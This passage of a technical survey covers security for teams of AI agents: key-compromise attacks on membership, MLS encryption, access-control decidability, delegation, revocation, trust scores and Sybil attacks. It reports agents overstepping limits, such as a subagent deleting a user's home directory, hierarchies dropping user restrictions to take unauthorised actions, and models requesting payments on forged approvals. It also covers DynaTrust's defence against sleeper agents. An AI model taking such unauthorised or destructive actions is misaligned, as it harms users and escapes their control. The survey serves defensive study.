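Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that an attack using former members' keys is possible in stake-based protocols. The same attack threatens a group whose members sign each new membership list. Suppose a group starts with members 1 to 7 and f = 2, and over a year it replaces members 1 to 5 with 8 to 12. An attacker then obtains the five former members' keys, perhaps from old backups or by buying them. Five signatures are a quorum of the original list, so the attacker can sign a different successor to that list, filled with its own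 identities.

An attacker can combine keys from members who have already left the group to create a false history. Current members remember what happened and ignore it, but a newcomer that knows only the original member list cannot tell it from the real one. The attack can work even if the group never had more than two Byzantine members at the same time and so stayed within its fault bound.

There are three common defences, each with its own assumptions.

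The first is key erasure. Members use a different signing key for each configuration and delete it once the next configuration takes effect. Some signature schemes allow this without changing the public key. They repeatedly replace the private key with a new one that can't be used to compute the old one. In the example, at least three of the seven original members must delete their keys, to leave the attacker with at most four. But nobody can verify that a member has deleted every copy, and a member that has left has little reason to delete its key and may be able to sell it.

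A newcomer can also start from a recent checkpoint, a short fingerprint of a configuration, and reject any history that does not include it. The newcomer then has to trust whoever supplies the checkpoint, such as the software's publisher or several independent operators. The checkpoint must also be recent enough that an attacker has not had time to collect a quorum of keys from that configuration's members. A member that has been offline long enough for an attacker to do so also needs a new checkpoint.

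In a signed chain of configurations, a quorum of the members on each list signs the next list. A newcomer that knows one genuine list can follow the signatures to the current one without trusting whoever sends it the chain. This stops an attacker who never had a quorum of keys, but it does not stop the attack above, in which the old keys sign a second chain. Two signed successors to the same list prove that someone misused the keys, but the newcomer discovers this only if it sees both. It therefore needs at least one honest contact or a public log that shows everyone the same entries.

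Combining the defences lets each one rely on weaker assumptions. For example, if a chain starts from a recent checkpoint, keys from before the checkpoint are useless, so members need to protect or delete only their later keys.

### Group keys in Messaging Layer Security

A group that encrypts its communication also needs an agreed list of members, since the list determines who can read the messages. Security under changing membership is probably better defined and analysed for encrypted group messaging than for any other kind of system. The main standard, Messaging Layer Security (MLS), was published in 2023 as *RFC 9420*, by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, and is designed for groups of two to several thousand members.

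MLS divides a group's history into a single sequence of epochs. In each epoch, a fixed set of members shares a secret from which they derive their encryption keys. Members can propose to add or remove someone, or to update their own keys. A message called a Commit puts one or more proposals into effect and starts the next epoch with a new secret.

MLS arranges members as the leaves of a binary tree to distribute that secret efficiently. Each node can have a public and a private key, and a member can know private keys only for nodes on the path from its own leaf to the root. Anyone can therefore encrypt a message to a whole branch with the public key at its top.

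Suppose a group has eight members, A to H, at the leaves of a binary tree with a key at every node, and A removes H. H knew the keys of its own leaf, the pair GH, the half EFGH and the root. A discards these keys, creates new ones on its own path and encrypts the new secrets four times, once each for B, the pair CD, the pair EF and G. Sending them to each remaining member separately would take six encryptions. In a full tree of 1,024 members, replacing one member's keys takes about ten encryptions instead of 1,023, although gaps left by earlier removals can increase the number.

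Before joining, an agent publishes a signed package containing its public key. A current member uses the package to add the agent, then sends it a Welcome message with the information it needs for the new epoch. The new member cannot decrypt messages sent before it joined. In an update, a member replaces its keys while keeping its place in the group, which locks out anyone who had copied the old keys.

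### What the two guarantees mean

Forward secrecy means messages stay secret even if an attacker later compromises a member. Post-compromise security means a group can become secure again after a compromise.

Suppose an attacker copies everything stored on B during epoch 5. Forward secrecy protects messages from epochs 1 to 4, provided that B has deleted the old keys. The attacker can read messages sent in epoch 5 after the theft. If B then sends an update and another member commits it, the attacker loses access when epoch 6 begins.

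Both guarantees depend on what members do. Group members share the encryption keys, so one member that keeps old keys puts everyone's past messages at risk. Members that stay offline for a long time are a particular concern, and Barnes and colleagues recommend removing them. Members also have to update regularly, usually every few hours or days, and an update helps only after other members have processed the Commit.

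If a group lets outsiders add themselves, an attacker who also has B's signing key can rejoin under B's name and even take B's place. Barnes and colleagues suggest also requiring a secret that members have shared in advance, which the attacker would have to steal separately.

MLS leaves the problem of competing lists to the application, which must have a rule for choosing one Commit when two members send different Commits based on the same epoch. A member must not apply its own Commit until it knows that the group will accept it. In a busy group, some members may never get a Commit accepted because other members' Commits are chosen every time.

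MLS relies on an authentication service, which confirms that a key belongs to a certain member, and a delivery service, which passes messages on. MLS protects the content of messages even if the delivery service is malicious, though that service can still block them. Members have to trust the authentication service, because it could present an impostor's key as a member's.

Barnes and colleagues leave the full security analysis to other work and refer to *RFC 9750* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025), the companion document that defines the security goals. Formal analyses usually study the part of MLS that produces a new group secret for each epoch. In these analyses, an attacker chooses when members join, leave and update, and can copy members' stored state at times it chooses. The proof must show that the attacker learns nothing about the secret of any epoch that those copies do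 not directly expose.

The simpler models assume that the attacker cannot forge messages and that all members receive Commits in the same order. Stronger models allow malicious members to send malformed messages, but still assume some way to check who owns each key. All of these models assume secure encryption and good random numbers, and forward secrecy requires members to delete old keys. A proof in one model does not automatically cover an implementation that, for example, keeps old keys in a backup.

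### Group encryption between agents

At least one messaging system for AI agents uses MLS. *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that carries messages between agents, including A2A protocol messages. SLIM is part of AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents. The SLIM specification is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed.

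MLS is optional in SLIM. In AGNTCY's sample code, a developer turns it on with a setting when creating a group. Without MLS, the nodes that route messages can read them, because any remaining encryption protects only the connection from one node to the next.

AGNTCY's *Groups* explains how membership changes. Each group has a moderator, usually the agent that created it, and only the moderator can invite or remove members. When it adds an agent, the moderator:

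1. finds the agent and invites it
2. receives the agent's MLS key package
3. sends the change and the Commit to all current members, who acknowledge it
4. sends the new agent a Welcome message.

Having one moderator avoids competing Commits but means that no quorum approves a change. A hijacked moderator can admit anyone, and the group closes if the moderator leaves.

AGNTCY says that changing keys when members join or leave provides "forward and post-compromise security", but post-compromise security also includes recovering after an attacker copies a current member's keys. Locking out former members does not achieve this, so the group must also update its keys regularly, even when membership stays the same. AGNTCY describes key changes when agents join, leave or come back online, so developers of long-lived groups should check whether anything else triggers them.

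SLIM also lets agents go offline without losing their membership. The group leaves them out of new keys until they return, which they can do without another invitation. This suits an agent that runs once a day, but it conflicts with the advice to remove members that are offline for too long. An attacker who steals such an agent's identity and stored state might be able to return in its place. Muscariello and colleagues require implementations to protect stored keys and credentials against unauthorised access.

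Even with MLS, a removed agent keeps everything it has already read. A malicious current member can read every message in the group and pass it on to outsiders.

In the team of seven, removing W4 from an encrypted group would stop W4 from reading new messages. But W3 would still have W4's notes and could send them to W5, correctly encrypted. Putting all seven agents in one group would also give W4 a direct message edge to the payment agent, which the company wanted to avoid. The company would need separate groups that follow the permitted edges, with the checker as the only agent that shares a group with the payment agent.

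## Rights that spread by delegation

Controlling who belongs to a group does not determine what its members may do. In the team of seven, only the payment agent P can spend money today, but agents can pass rights to one another, and the recipients may pass them on again. The company needs to know in advance whether W3, which reads suppliers' e-mail, could ever obtain the right to pay, given the present rights and the rules for passing them on.

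### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formalized this question in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their access matrix has a row for every agent and a column for everything an agent can have rights over, including other agents. Each cell lists the rights that the row's agent has over the column's item.

The matrix can change only through a fixed list of commands. Each command performs a series of operations if certain rights are in certain cells. These conditions can require a right to be present, but not absent. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys an agent or object.

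Suppose the company allows these commands:

| Command | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spawn(x, y) | None | Creates agent y, and x supervises y |
| Delegate(x, y) | x can pay and x supervises y | y can pay |
| Hand over(x, y, z) | x supervises y | z also supervises y |

At the start, only P can pay, P supervises nobody, and the coordinator C supervises the workers. With just the first two commands, W3 can never pay. P can give the right to pay only to agents it has spawned, and they can give it only to agents they have spawned, so it is an invariant that only P and its descendants can pay. The third command breaks this invariant because it lets C hand supervision of W3 to P, which can then delegate the right to W3.

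The analysis assumes that agents will use any command whose condition holds, which makes almost every system look unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing from the matrix any agents that the owner trusts not to pass on the right. If the company trusts C never to hand over supervision, it can remove C, and W3 is then safe again.

### Why no program can answer the question for every system

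It was easy to find an invariant for three commands, but Harrison and colleagues prove that no program can decide safety for every matrix and every list of commands. Their proof turns a Turing machine into a system of agents. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A table of rules gives what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it ever reaches its final state.

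Each agent represents one cell of the tape and owns the agent that represents the next cell. The symbol in a cell is a right that the agent has over itself. The agent under the head has one more right over itself, which represents the machine's state, and the last agent has a right called "end".

Every move in the machine's table becomes a command. For example, suppose the machine must write Y, move left and enter state p when it reads X in state q. The corresponding command applies to two neighbouring agents if the first owns the second and the second has the rights q and X. It deletes those two rights, gives Y to the second agent and gives p to the first.

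| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | X, q | Y | Z, end |
| After | W, p | Y | Y | Z, end |

If the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new agent, gives it the blank symbol and transfers the "end" right to it. At most one command applies at any moment, so the agents simulate the machine exactly. Some agent obtains the right that represents the final state if and only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could decide safety for every system could therefore decide whether any given machine reaches its final state, and no program can do that.

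The proof relies on creating new agents because a Turing machine can use unlimited tape. If no agents can be created, the matrix has a limited number of configurations, and a program could in principle try them all. Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but probably not in a moderate amount of time. Seven agents and three kinds of right already give 2^147 possible matrices, or about 10^44.

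Deciding whether a right can leak is easier if each command performs only one operation. A command can then create an agent or hand out a right, but not both, so all new agents start out the same and one of them is enough for the analysis. The problem is NP-complete if the list of commands is part of the input, and takes polynomial time for any fixed list. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be realistic, and even the Spawn command above would not be allowed, because it performs two operations.

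Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the proof for one-operation commands and corrected it in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The proof ignored deletions, but under the 1976 definition, deleting a right from a cell and entering it again counts as a leak. The result still holds. They also proved that the problem remains undecidable for one named agent, one named object and one right, as in the company's question about W3.

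A designer can still prove that a particular system is safe, as the invariant for the first two commands shows. The results rule out a general checker that works for any rules a designer writes.

### Fixed rules that make the question easy

In the take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder (1977) analysed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, every system uses the same few rules instead of defining its own commands. An agent with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other has. An agent with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Agents can also give up rights and create new agents, with any rights over them.

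If all agents cooperate, one agent can obtain another's right exactly when a chain of take and grant edges connects them. The direction of the edges makes no difference, because a new agent can serve as a go-between. Suppose that P has the take right over W3, but W3 has no rights over P:

1. W3 creates an agent N and has both take and grant rights over it.
2. P takes from W3 the right to grant to N.
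3. P grants N the right to pay.
4. W3 takes the right to pay from N.

Agents not connected by such a chain never become connected, because the rules copy rights only within a connected group and a new agent is connected only to its creator. A program therefore only needs to find the connected groups in the initial graph, which takes time proportional to the size of that graph, no matter how many agents are created later.

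The analysis is fast because the rules are fixed. Each rule copies rights along a single edge, so a designer cannot combine conditions and deletions to use new agents as the tape of a Turing machine. But the company cannot express a rule such as "P may pass on its right only if the checker agrees", so an agent with the grant right can hand over every right it has.

### Policies that several parties control

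Often the company controls only some of the statements that determine who has a right. Li, Winsborough and Mitchell (2003), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, study policies in which each party defines its own roles, and a role can stand for a right. There are four types of statement:

- A.r ← D puts D in A's role r.
- A.r ← B.s puts every member of B's role s in A.r.
- A.r ← B.s ∩ D.t puts everyone in A.r who belongs to both B.s and D.t.
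- A.r ← A.s.t looks at each member of A.s and puts everyone in that member's role t in A.r. A company could use it for "anyone whom one of my managers names as a deputy".

Some roles are growth-restricted, meaning nobody can add statements that define them, and some are shrink-restricted, meaning nobody can remove such statements. Any other change is allowed. An organisation would normally restrict its own roles in both ways and repeat the analysis before it changes them.

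Suppose the finance department F has this policy, together with the coordinator:

1. F.pay ← P
2. F.pay ← P.deputy ∩ C.staff
3. C.staff ← W1
4. C.staff ← W3.referral

P can pay, and so can anyone who is both P's deputy and on the coordinator's staff. The staff consists of W1 and anyone W3 refers. No one can add or remove statements that define F.pay or C.staff, but P and W3 can change their own roles freely.

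W5 could eventually be allowed to pay. To check this, assume that the unrestricted roles P.deputy and W3.referral contain everyone. Statement 4 then puts everyone on the staff, and statement 2 lets everyone pay. W5 gains this right if W3 refers it and P names it as a deputy. Without statement 4, W1 would be the only staff member, and nobody except P and W1 could ever pay.

A similar calculation shows who can never lose the right. It removes every statement defining a role that may shrink. Statement 1 remains, so P can always pay.

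This method works because the policies are monotonic, meaning that an extra statement can add members to a role but never remove any. Checking one worst case therefore covers every future, however many new agents appear. Li and colleagues prove that such questions about a named agent can be answered in polynomial time.

A containment question is whether every member of one role will always belong to another. For example, if the company permanently adds P to the staff, everyone who can pay will always be a member of staff. This is true even when W5 can pay, because W3 can put W5 on the staff. A containment guarantee therefore limits who can pay only as much as the rules limit who can join the staff.

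In the journal version of their paper, Li and colleagues give the complexity of containment for four sets of statement types:

| Statements allowed | Complexity of containment |
|---|---|
| The first two types | Polynomial time |
| Those two and intersections | coNP-complete |
| Those two and linked roles such as A.s.t | PSPACE-complete |
| All four types | Decidable, in coNEXP |

A coNP-complete problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one. In the last case, the smallest counterexample may be exponentially larger than the policy. The analysis also assumes that restrictions never change, so it does not cover a rule that freezes a role only while a certain agent belongs to another role.

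### Rights as references

In an object-capability system, an agent does not appear on a list of those who may pay. It has a reference to the payment service that nobody can forge, and this reference is both the address and the right to use it. An agent can acquire a reference in only four ways:

- Initial state: it has the reference when the system starts.
- Creation: it creates another agent and receives a reference to it.
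- Endowment: its creator gives it some of the creator's own references.
- Introduction: an agent with references to both Y and Z sends Y the reference to Z.

These rules limit which graphs can arise later. As in the take-grant model, two groups with no references between them can never become connected. Within a group, though, the limit may be too loose to help. For example, the checker K has a reference to P, to which it sends approved requests, and a reference to C, to which it reports results. K could therefore give C its reference to P, and C could pass that reference on to every worker.

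A tighter limit requires knowing how K behaves. If K is an ordinary program, a proof may show that it never passes on its reference to P. No comparable proof exists for a language model, so the software around the model has to enforce the limit. It can keep the real reference outside the model's text and block it from being sent to anyone else. If the reference is a secret password in the model's prompt, any message K writes can contain it, so every message edge becomes a possible introduction.

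### Persuading an agent that has the right

An agent that lacks a right can still benefit from it by getting another agent to use it. Norm Hardy called this the confused deputy problem in 1988. His example was a compiler that could write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also contained billing records. A user who could not write to those records named them as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote them.

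In the company, W5 could send K a convincing but false payment request, which K approves and P pays. The company would lose the money without any change to the access matrix. An analysis of who can obtain the right to pay would correctly show that W5 never has it.

Harrison and colleagues include such cases by defining an indirect right, which lets one agent read a file through another that has access to it. A command gives the first agent the right to read the file and immediately removes that right. The matrix ends up unchanged, but the temporary right counts as a leak. To do the same for payments, an analyst has to add an indirect right for every agent whose messages can influence K or P.

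Forbidding agents to pass on rights does not solve the problem either. *Developing Secure Agent Systems Using Delegation Based Trust Management* (Kagal, Finin and Joshi, 2002) describes an early framework in which agent A can delegate a service to agent B without allowing B to delegate it further. If B tries to delegate it to agent C, the delegation fails, but B can still use the service on C's behalf. The paper also describes a scheme by Hu that always allowed further delegation, because Hu knew of no reliable way to prevent it.

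Capabilities help when the requester has to supply the access right with the request. Hardy's user could not have supplied a reference to the billing records, and the compiler would not have needed to use its own. The company could likewise require each payment request to include a reference to a genuine purchase order. Capabilities do not help if the deputy must judge for itself whether a request is justified, as K must, because K could still accept a false invoice for a genuine order.

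### Who speaks, who authorises and who acts

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate three structures: who can send messages to whom, which groups of signers can approve an action, and which agents can request it from a tool. They define an action's authority cut as the size of the smallest group whose signatures are enough to approve it. An attacker has to compromise at least that many signers to get valid approval for a false claim. For a payment, the cut is one if any single signer can approve it and two if two of three must sign.

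In the experiments, an agent received a claim, for instance that someone had approved an expense. It then had to request payment, do something safe such as ask for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task came in two versions with the same text, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. The agent could not tell the versions apart, so comparing them measured how far it relied on what it was told.

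One experiment gave four models approvals with invalid proofs, in 48 tasks and 2,688 initial calls. The tool checked each proof before acting.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column follows from the design, since the tool rejects every invalid proof. The requests are the main finding, because they show that two of the models would have carried out about half of these actions without the check.

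More convincing credentials did not help agents tell true claims from false ones. In 24 other tasks, authenticated delegation raised the rate at which Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by about as much when it was true.

The route a message took made little difference if its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons, covering 120 tasks and four models, showed a clear effect of ten points or more. When relays could rewrite messages, the effects were larger but inconsistent. In one comparison of two routes, the rate of false actions differed by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and not at all for Nemotron.

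The test of the authority cut itself is much weaker. The researchers included only models that behaved as expected in a pilot, and only Llama qualified. It never acted on a false claim when too few signers were compromised and always did when enough were. The researchers also failed to complete an experiment that combined all three structures. All tasks were synthetic, so the figures do not measure how often agents make such mistakes in real use.

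In the team of seven, the authority cut for payments is one, because P pays whatever K approves. The company could require two of three checkers to agree, but this may not raise the cut if the checkers share a model, because the cut counts only signers that an attacker has to compromise separately. Requiring a second signature can also block legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude carried out only 0.8% of justified actions.

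### Restrictions that get lost on the way

Delegation can also go wrong without an attacker. In July 2026, a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident and tests how often agents lose a user's restrictions when they delegate work.

Each of their 600 tasks combines work the user wants done with actions the user has reserved. In one, agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but may not issue it before the user approves, although they have the tools to do so. The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents, to networks of peers, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work and only the workers at the bottom use tools. The table shows averages over five models.

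| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85% |
| Two to eight peers | 0.6–0.8% | 86–87% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 94% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 99% |

The third level of supervisors hardly improved completion but led to many more unauthorised actions. The number of agents does not explain the difference, because eight peers did far better than a hierarchy with eight workers. In a hierarchy, workers know the user's wishes only as a supervisor has restated them. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, however many levels followed. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and tool use, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth.

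Unauthorised actions were more common when a hierarchy mixed models. They occurred in 1.0% of tasks when all agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and in about 9% when all ran the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. With Sol as the lead and Nano as the workers, the rate was 24.9%, an increase that testing each model separately would not have revealed. Sol often left out the restriction when it restated the task, but Sol workers usually avoided unauthorised actions anyway, while Nano workers did not.

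Xu and colleagues compared two defences. In both, a separate agent first reads the user's request and sets a policy that marks each tool as allowed, needing approval or forbidden. In the first defence, the system checks every tool call against this original policy. In the second, each agent passes on a copy of the policy when it delegates work and may narrow the copy but never widen it, as in many capability systems.

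The second defence eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary tool calls and reduced completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Supervisors could not foresee what workers would need, so they removed too much. Checking against the original request let some unauthorised actions through but blocked at most 3.5% of necessary calls. The tests automatically granted every approval that a policy required, so a real user could have stopped some of the remaining violations by refusing.

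The rule that rights may only shrink still guarantees that no agent gains a right through delegation. The results show how much useful work can be lost when language models decide which rights to remove. The restrictions in these results existed only as text. The workers had the payment tool all along, so an access matrix would have shown them with the right to pay from the start. If the company knows in advance that a worker never needs to pay, it is safer not to give that worker the tool.

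### Taking rights back

In the access matrix, an owner can remove an agent's right instantly by deleting it from a cell, but this does not remove copies the agent has already passed on. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes recording each delegation with a link to the one it came from. The links form a set of trees, so an administrator can trace any action back to the original grant and find every right that depends on a grant they want to cancel.

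Agents in different places usually prove their rights with credentials, which are signed files or tokens. Suppose F gives P a credential to pay, and P gives a helper Q a credential that depends on it. A service that checks the whole chain has to verify every signature and make sure that P was allowed to delegate and that neither credential has expired or been revoked. If F revokes P's credential, Q's stops working too.

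OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard that developers can also apply to agents, lets a service exchange one token for another. The new token can list everyone in the delegation chain, but services must consider only the current holder when they decide on access. Earlier holders are listed only for information. The standard also does not require that revoking the old token cancel the new one, so a company that relies on token exchange has to check whether its software does this.

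The simplest way to end a right is to let the credential expire. If it lasts for time L and has age a when the company removes the agent, the agent can keep using it for L − a. With a revocation list, the time is at most

min(L − a, d + u),

where d is the delay before the issuer lists the credential and u is the time between a service's updates of its copy of the list.

Suppose a helper agent needs 30 seconds to make one payment, and the company removes the agent as soon as it finishes. The table covers the case where the issuer lists the credential immediately.

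| Arrangement | Longest time the removed agent can still pay |
|---|---|
| 60-minute credential, no revocation list | 59 minutes 30 seconds |
| 60-minute credential, list updated every 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60-second credential, no list | 30 seconds |
| Service asks the issuer before every payment | Only until a payment already in progress ends |

In the first case, the credential remains valid for 119 times as long as the task took. At one payment every two seconds, a hijacked agent could make 1,785 more payments.

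Shortening the time that a compromised or revoked credential stays usable makes the system depend more on the issuer. An agent that runs all day has to renew a 60-second credential 1,440 times, compared with 24 times for a 60-minute one. If the issuer is unreachable, agents with short-lived credentials soon have to stop. A service that cannot update its revocation list must either refuse valid requests or risk accepting revoked credentials.

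Delegation can prolong exposure. If an agent can issue a new 60-minute credential just before its own expires, a chain of three can last almost three hours. To prevent this, no credential should outlast the one it depends on. Kagal and colleagues use short-lived certificates but give longer-lived ones to agents with better reputations, so hijacking a trusted agent gives an attacker more time.

Ending a right also does not undo what an agent has already started. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several effects that can outlast a task, including stored data and follow-up operations that nobody authorised. If the removed helper has scheduled a payment for next week, the payment will still go through unless the service checks the credential again when the payment is due.

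## Trust scores that follow behaviour

Revoking a right is an all-or-nothing decision that someone has to make. Many systems also give each agent a trust score, a number that changes with the agent's behaviour and determines how far others rely on it. In the team of seven that pays suppliers, the checker could read W1's requests less closely after a hundred correct ones, or the coordinator could stop giving work to W5 after several bad ones.

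### Scores from an agent's own record

In 2002, Jøsang and Ismail proposed beta reputation, which divides the good evidence about an agent by all the evidence:

T = α / (α + β)

Suppose that an agent behaves well with a fixed but unknown probability, and that every value is equally likely at first. After r good acts and s bad ones, this probability has a beta distribution with α = r + 1 and β = s + 1. The trust score is its expected value, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A newcomer scores 0.5, and an agent with eight good acts and no bad ones scores 0.9.

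The probability can change if someone hijacks the agent. Many versions therefore multiply α and β by a forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, before each update, so that recent acts count more. Many also count each bad act several times.

Each score depends only on that agent's own record, so agents can join or leave without changing anyone else's score. However, the designer has to choose a starting score for newcomers, and any agent whose score falls below it gains by rejoining under a new name.

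### Combining reports

Agents often have to judge others they have never dealt with. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, combine everyone's experience into one global score per agent. Agent i subtracts its bad experiences with agent j from its good ones to get s_ij, then turns the results into shares:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

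Each agent's score t_j is the sum of the shares others give it, weighted by their own scores. The system repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

t_j ← (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j

The values p_j divide a fixed amount of trust among a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders, and the parameter a determines how much these values count. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

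Because shares are relative, an agent's score can change even if its behaviour doesn't. If the coordinator has six net good experiences with W1 and two with W2, W2 gets a quarter of the coordinator's trust. If W1 leaves, W2 gets all of it. The formula also gives a score of zero to both strangers and known cheats. In the simulations, Kamvar and colleagues let agents choose a source with a score of zero 10% of the time, because newcomers could otherwise never earn trust.

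Subjective logic, which Jøsang also developed, distinguishes strangers from cheats by dividing an opinion into belief r/(r + s + 2), disbelief s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty 2/(r + s + 2). If the coordinator's belief in W3 is 0.8 and W3's belief in W5 is 0.9, the coordinator's belief in W5 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The coordinator's doubts about W3 increase its uncertainty about W5, not its disbelief. The coordinator can combine independent reports by adding their evidence, but if two reports come from the same source, it counts the same evidence twice.

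Theodorakopoulos and Baras (2006) describe a family of path-based models. In one of them, each opinion has a trust value and a confidence value. An agent multiplies the trust values along each path, does the same with the confidence values, and adopts the result from the path with the highest confidence.

| Path from the coordinator to W5 | Trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Through W3 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 |
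| Through W1 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

The coordinator adopts W3's favourable opinion of W5, partly because W3 claims complete certainty. If W3 leaves, the coordinator's trust in W5 falls from 0.9 to 0.36, although W5 has done nothing to cause the drop. A newcomer remains unknown until an agent connected to the coordinator has an opinion of it.

### Scores and false identities

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) prove that no symmetric function for scoring agents in a trust graph is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on its position in the graph and not on who it is.

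The attacker can use false identities to copy the entire honest network, with itself as the only link between the original and the copy. The two halves have the same structure, so a symmetric function must give the most trusted agent and its copy the same score.

A function can avoid this if it measures trust from a particular starting point, such as the coordinator. There are two levels of protection:

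- Value: none of the attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker could with one identity.
- Rank: none of them can overtake an agent that used to score higher than the attacker.

A score based only on the best path protects both value and rank, provided that a path never gains value as it gets longer. In the example above, the coordinator's confidence in any identity behind W3 cannot exceed 0.8. A score based on the maximum flow of trust through the graph protects value but not rank. An attacker can split into two unlinked identities, one that receives trust and another that passes it on. Agents who used to receive trust through the attacker then lose it and may drop below the attacker in rank.

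These definitions compare individual scores, but an attacker may control many identities. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that many low-scoring identities can together obtain much more work than the attacker has contributed. For example, if every agent with a score above 0.5 may spend £100 without a second check, a hundred identities with a score of 0.6 can spend £10,000 without one.

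EigenTrust starts from a set of pre-trusted agents, but attackers can still inflate their scores by trusting only one another. Suppose the attackers receive an amount x of trust from honest agents each round, and the system redirects a fraction a of all trust to the pre-trusted agents. The attackers' total trust S then settles where S = x + (1 − a)S, so S = x/a. With a = 0.1, they hold ten times what honest agents give them each round. A larger a limits this but gives the pre-trusted agents more influence over everyone's score. Stannat and colleagues note that personalised PageRank, which uses the same kind of formula, can be attacked this way with just one false identity.

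In EigenTrust's simulations, only about 10% of downloads were fake even when up to 70% of agents were malicious, provided they acted separately, and these fakes were largely due to honest agents' mistakes. The simulations assumed that the system computed the scores correctly. In practice, several other agents compute each score and vote on the result, and Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group controlling over 40% of the network could influence these votes. When an agent leaves, it passes the scores it was computing to a neighbour.

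Cheng and Friedman's theorems concern a static graph. The impossibility result also holds for changing graphs, since a static graph is a special case, but the protection against false identities may not. If scores outlast the recommendations behind them, one honest agent's trust can support several false identities one after another.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a reputation system that limits the damage each malicious user can do. This limit holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible preferences. Because the limit is per user, an attacker with many identities can still do more damage in total.

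### How DynaTrust works

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies beta scores to teams of language-model agents. It targets sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger activates them. It represents the system as a dynamic trust graph containing the agents, the permitted channels between them, and each agent's private memory and current score. Every agent starts with a score of 1.0.

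When one agent sends another an instruction, DynaTrust does the following:

1. A small language model screens the instruction. If it is clearly harmless, the recipient carries it out.
2. Otherwise, the system selects a jury of agents with sufficient trust whose roles fit the task. Juror j estimates the risk as a number S_j from 0 to 1 and reports its confidence C_j.
3. A juror votes to block if S_j is above a threshold, for example 0.85. The system weights each vote by the juror's score times its confidence, T_j × C_j, and calculates the weighted share of votes to block.
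4. It updates the sender's score. A safe act adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to β. The weight ω is higher for more critical tasks, and the penalty Ψ is much greater than 1.
5. If the score falls below a threshold such as 0.3, the system removes all the agent's connections and starts a replica with the same role and neighbours but an empty memory.

The jurors report their own confidence, which gives a compromised juror an advantage. If three jurors have equal scores, two unsure ones with a confidence of 0.5 each together have no more influence than one liar with a confidence of 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group that dominates one field of expertise could get past the jury.

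### What the tests found

Li and colleagues mixed HumanEval programming tasks with harmful AdvBench requests at a ratio of five to one. They made some of the programming agents sleepers and tested four frameworks (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The main baseline, AgentShield, judges each interaction separately. It blocked 48.7% of attacks on average.

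| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The abstract gives the improvement over AgentShield as 41.7%, but the averages differ by 43.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues also write that the rate stayed above 86%, but it was 85.41% with AutoGen and DeepSeek-V3. For some combinations, the share of attacks DynaTrust blocked and the share the model itself refused add up to more than 100%, so they cannot have the same denominator.

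They also tested parts of the system separately. The table averages their results over all 20 combinations of framework and model.

| Parts in use | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Everything except score updates | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 2.4% |

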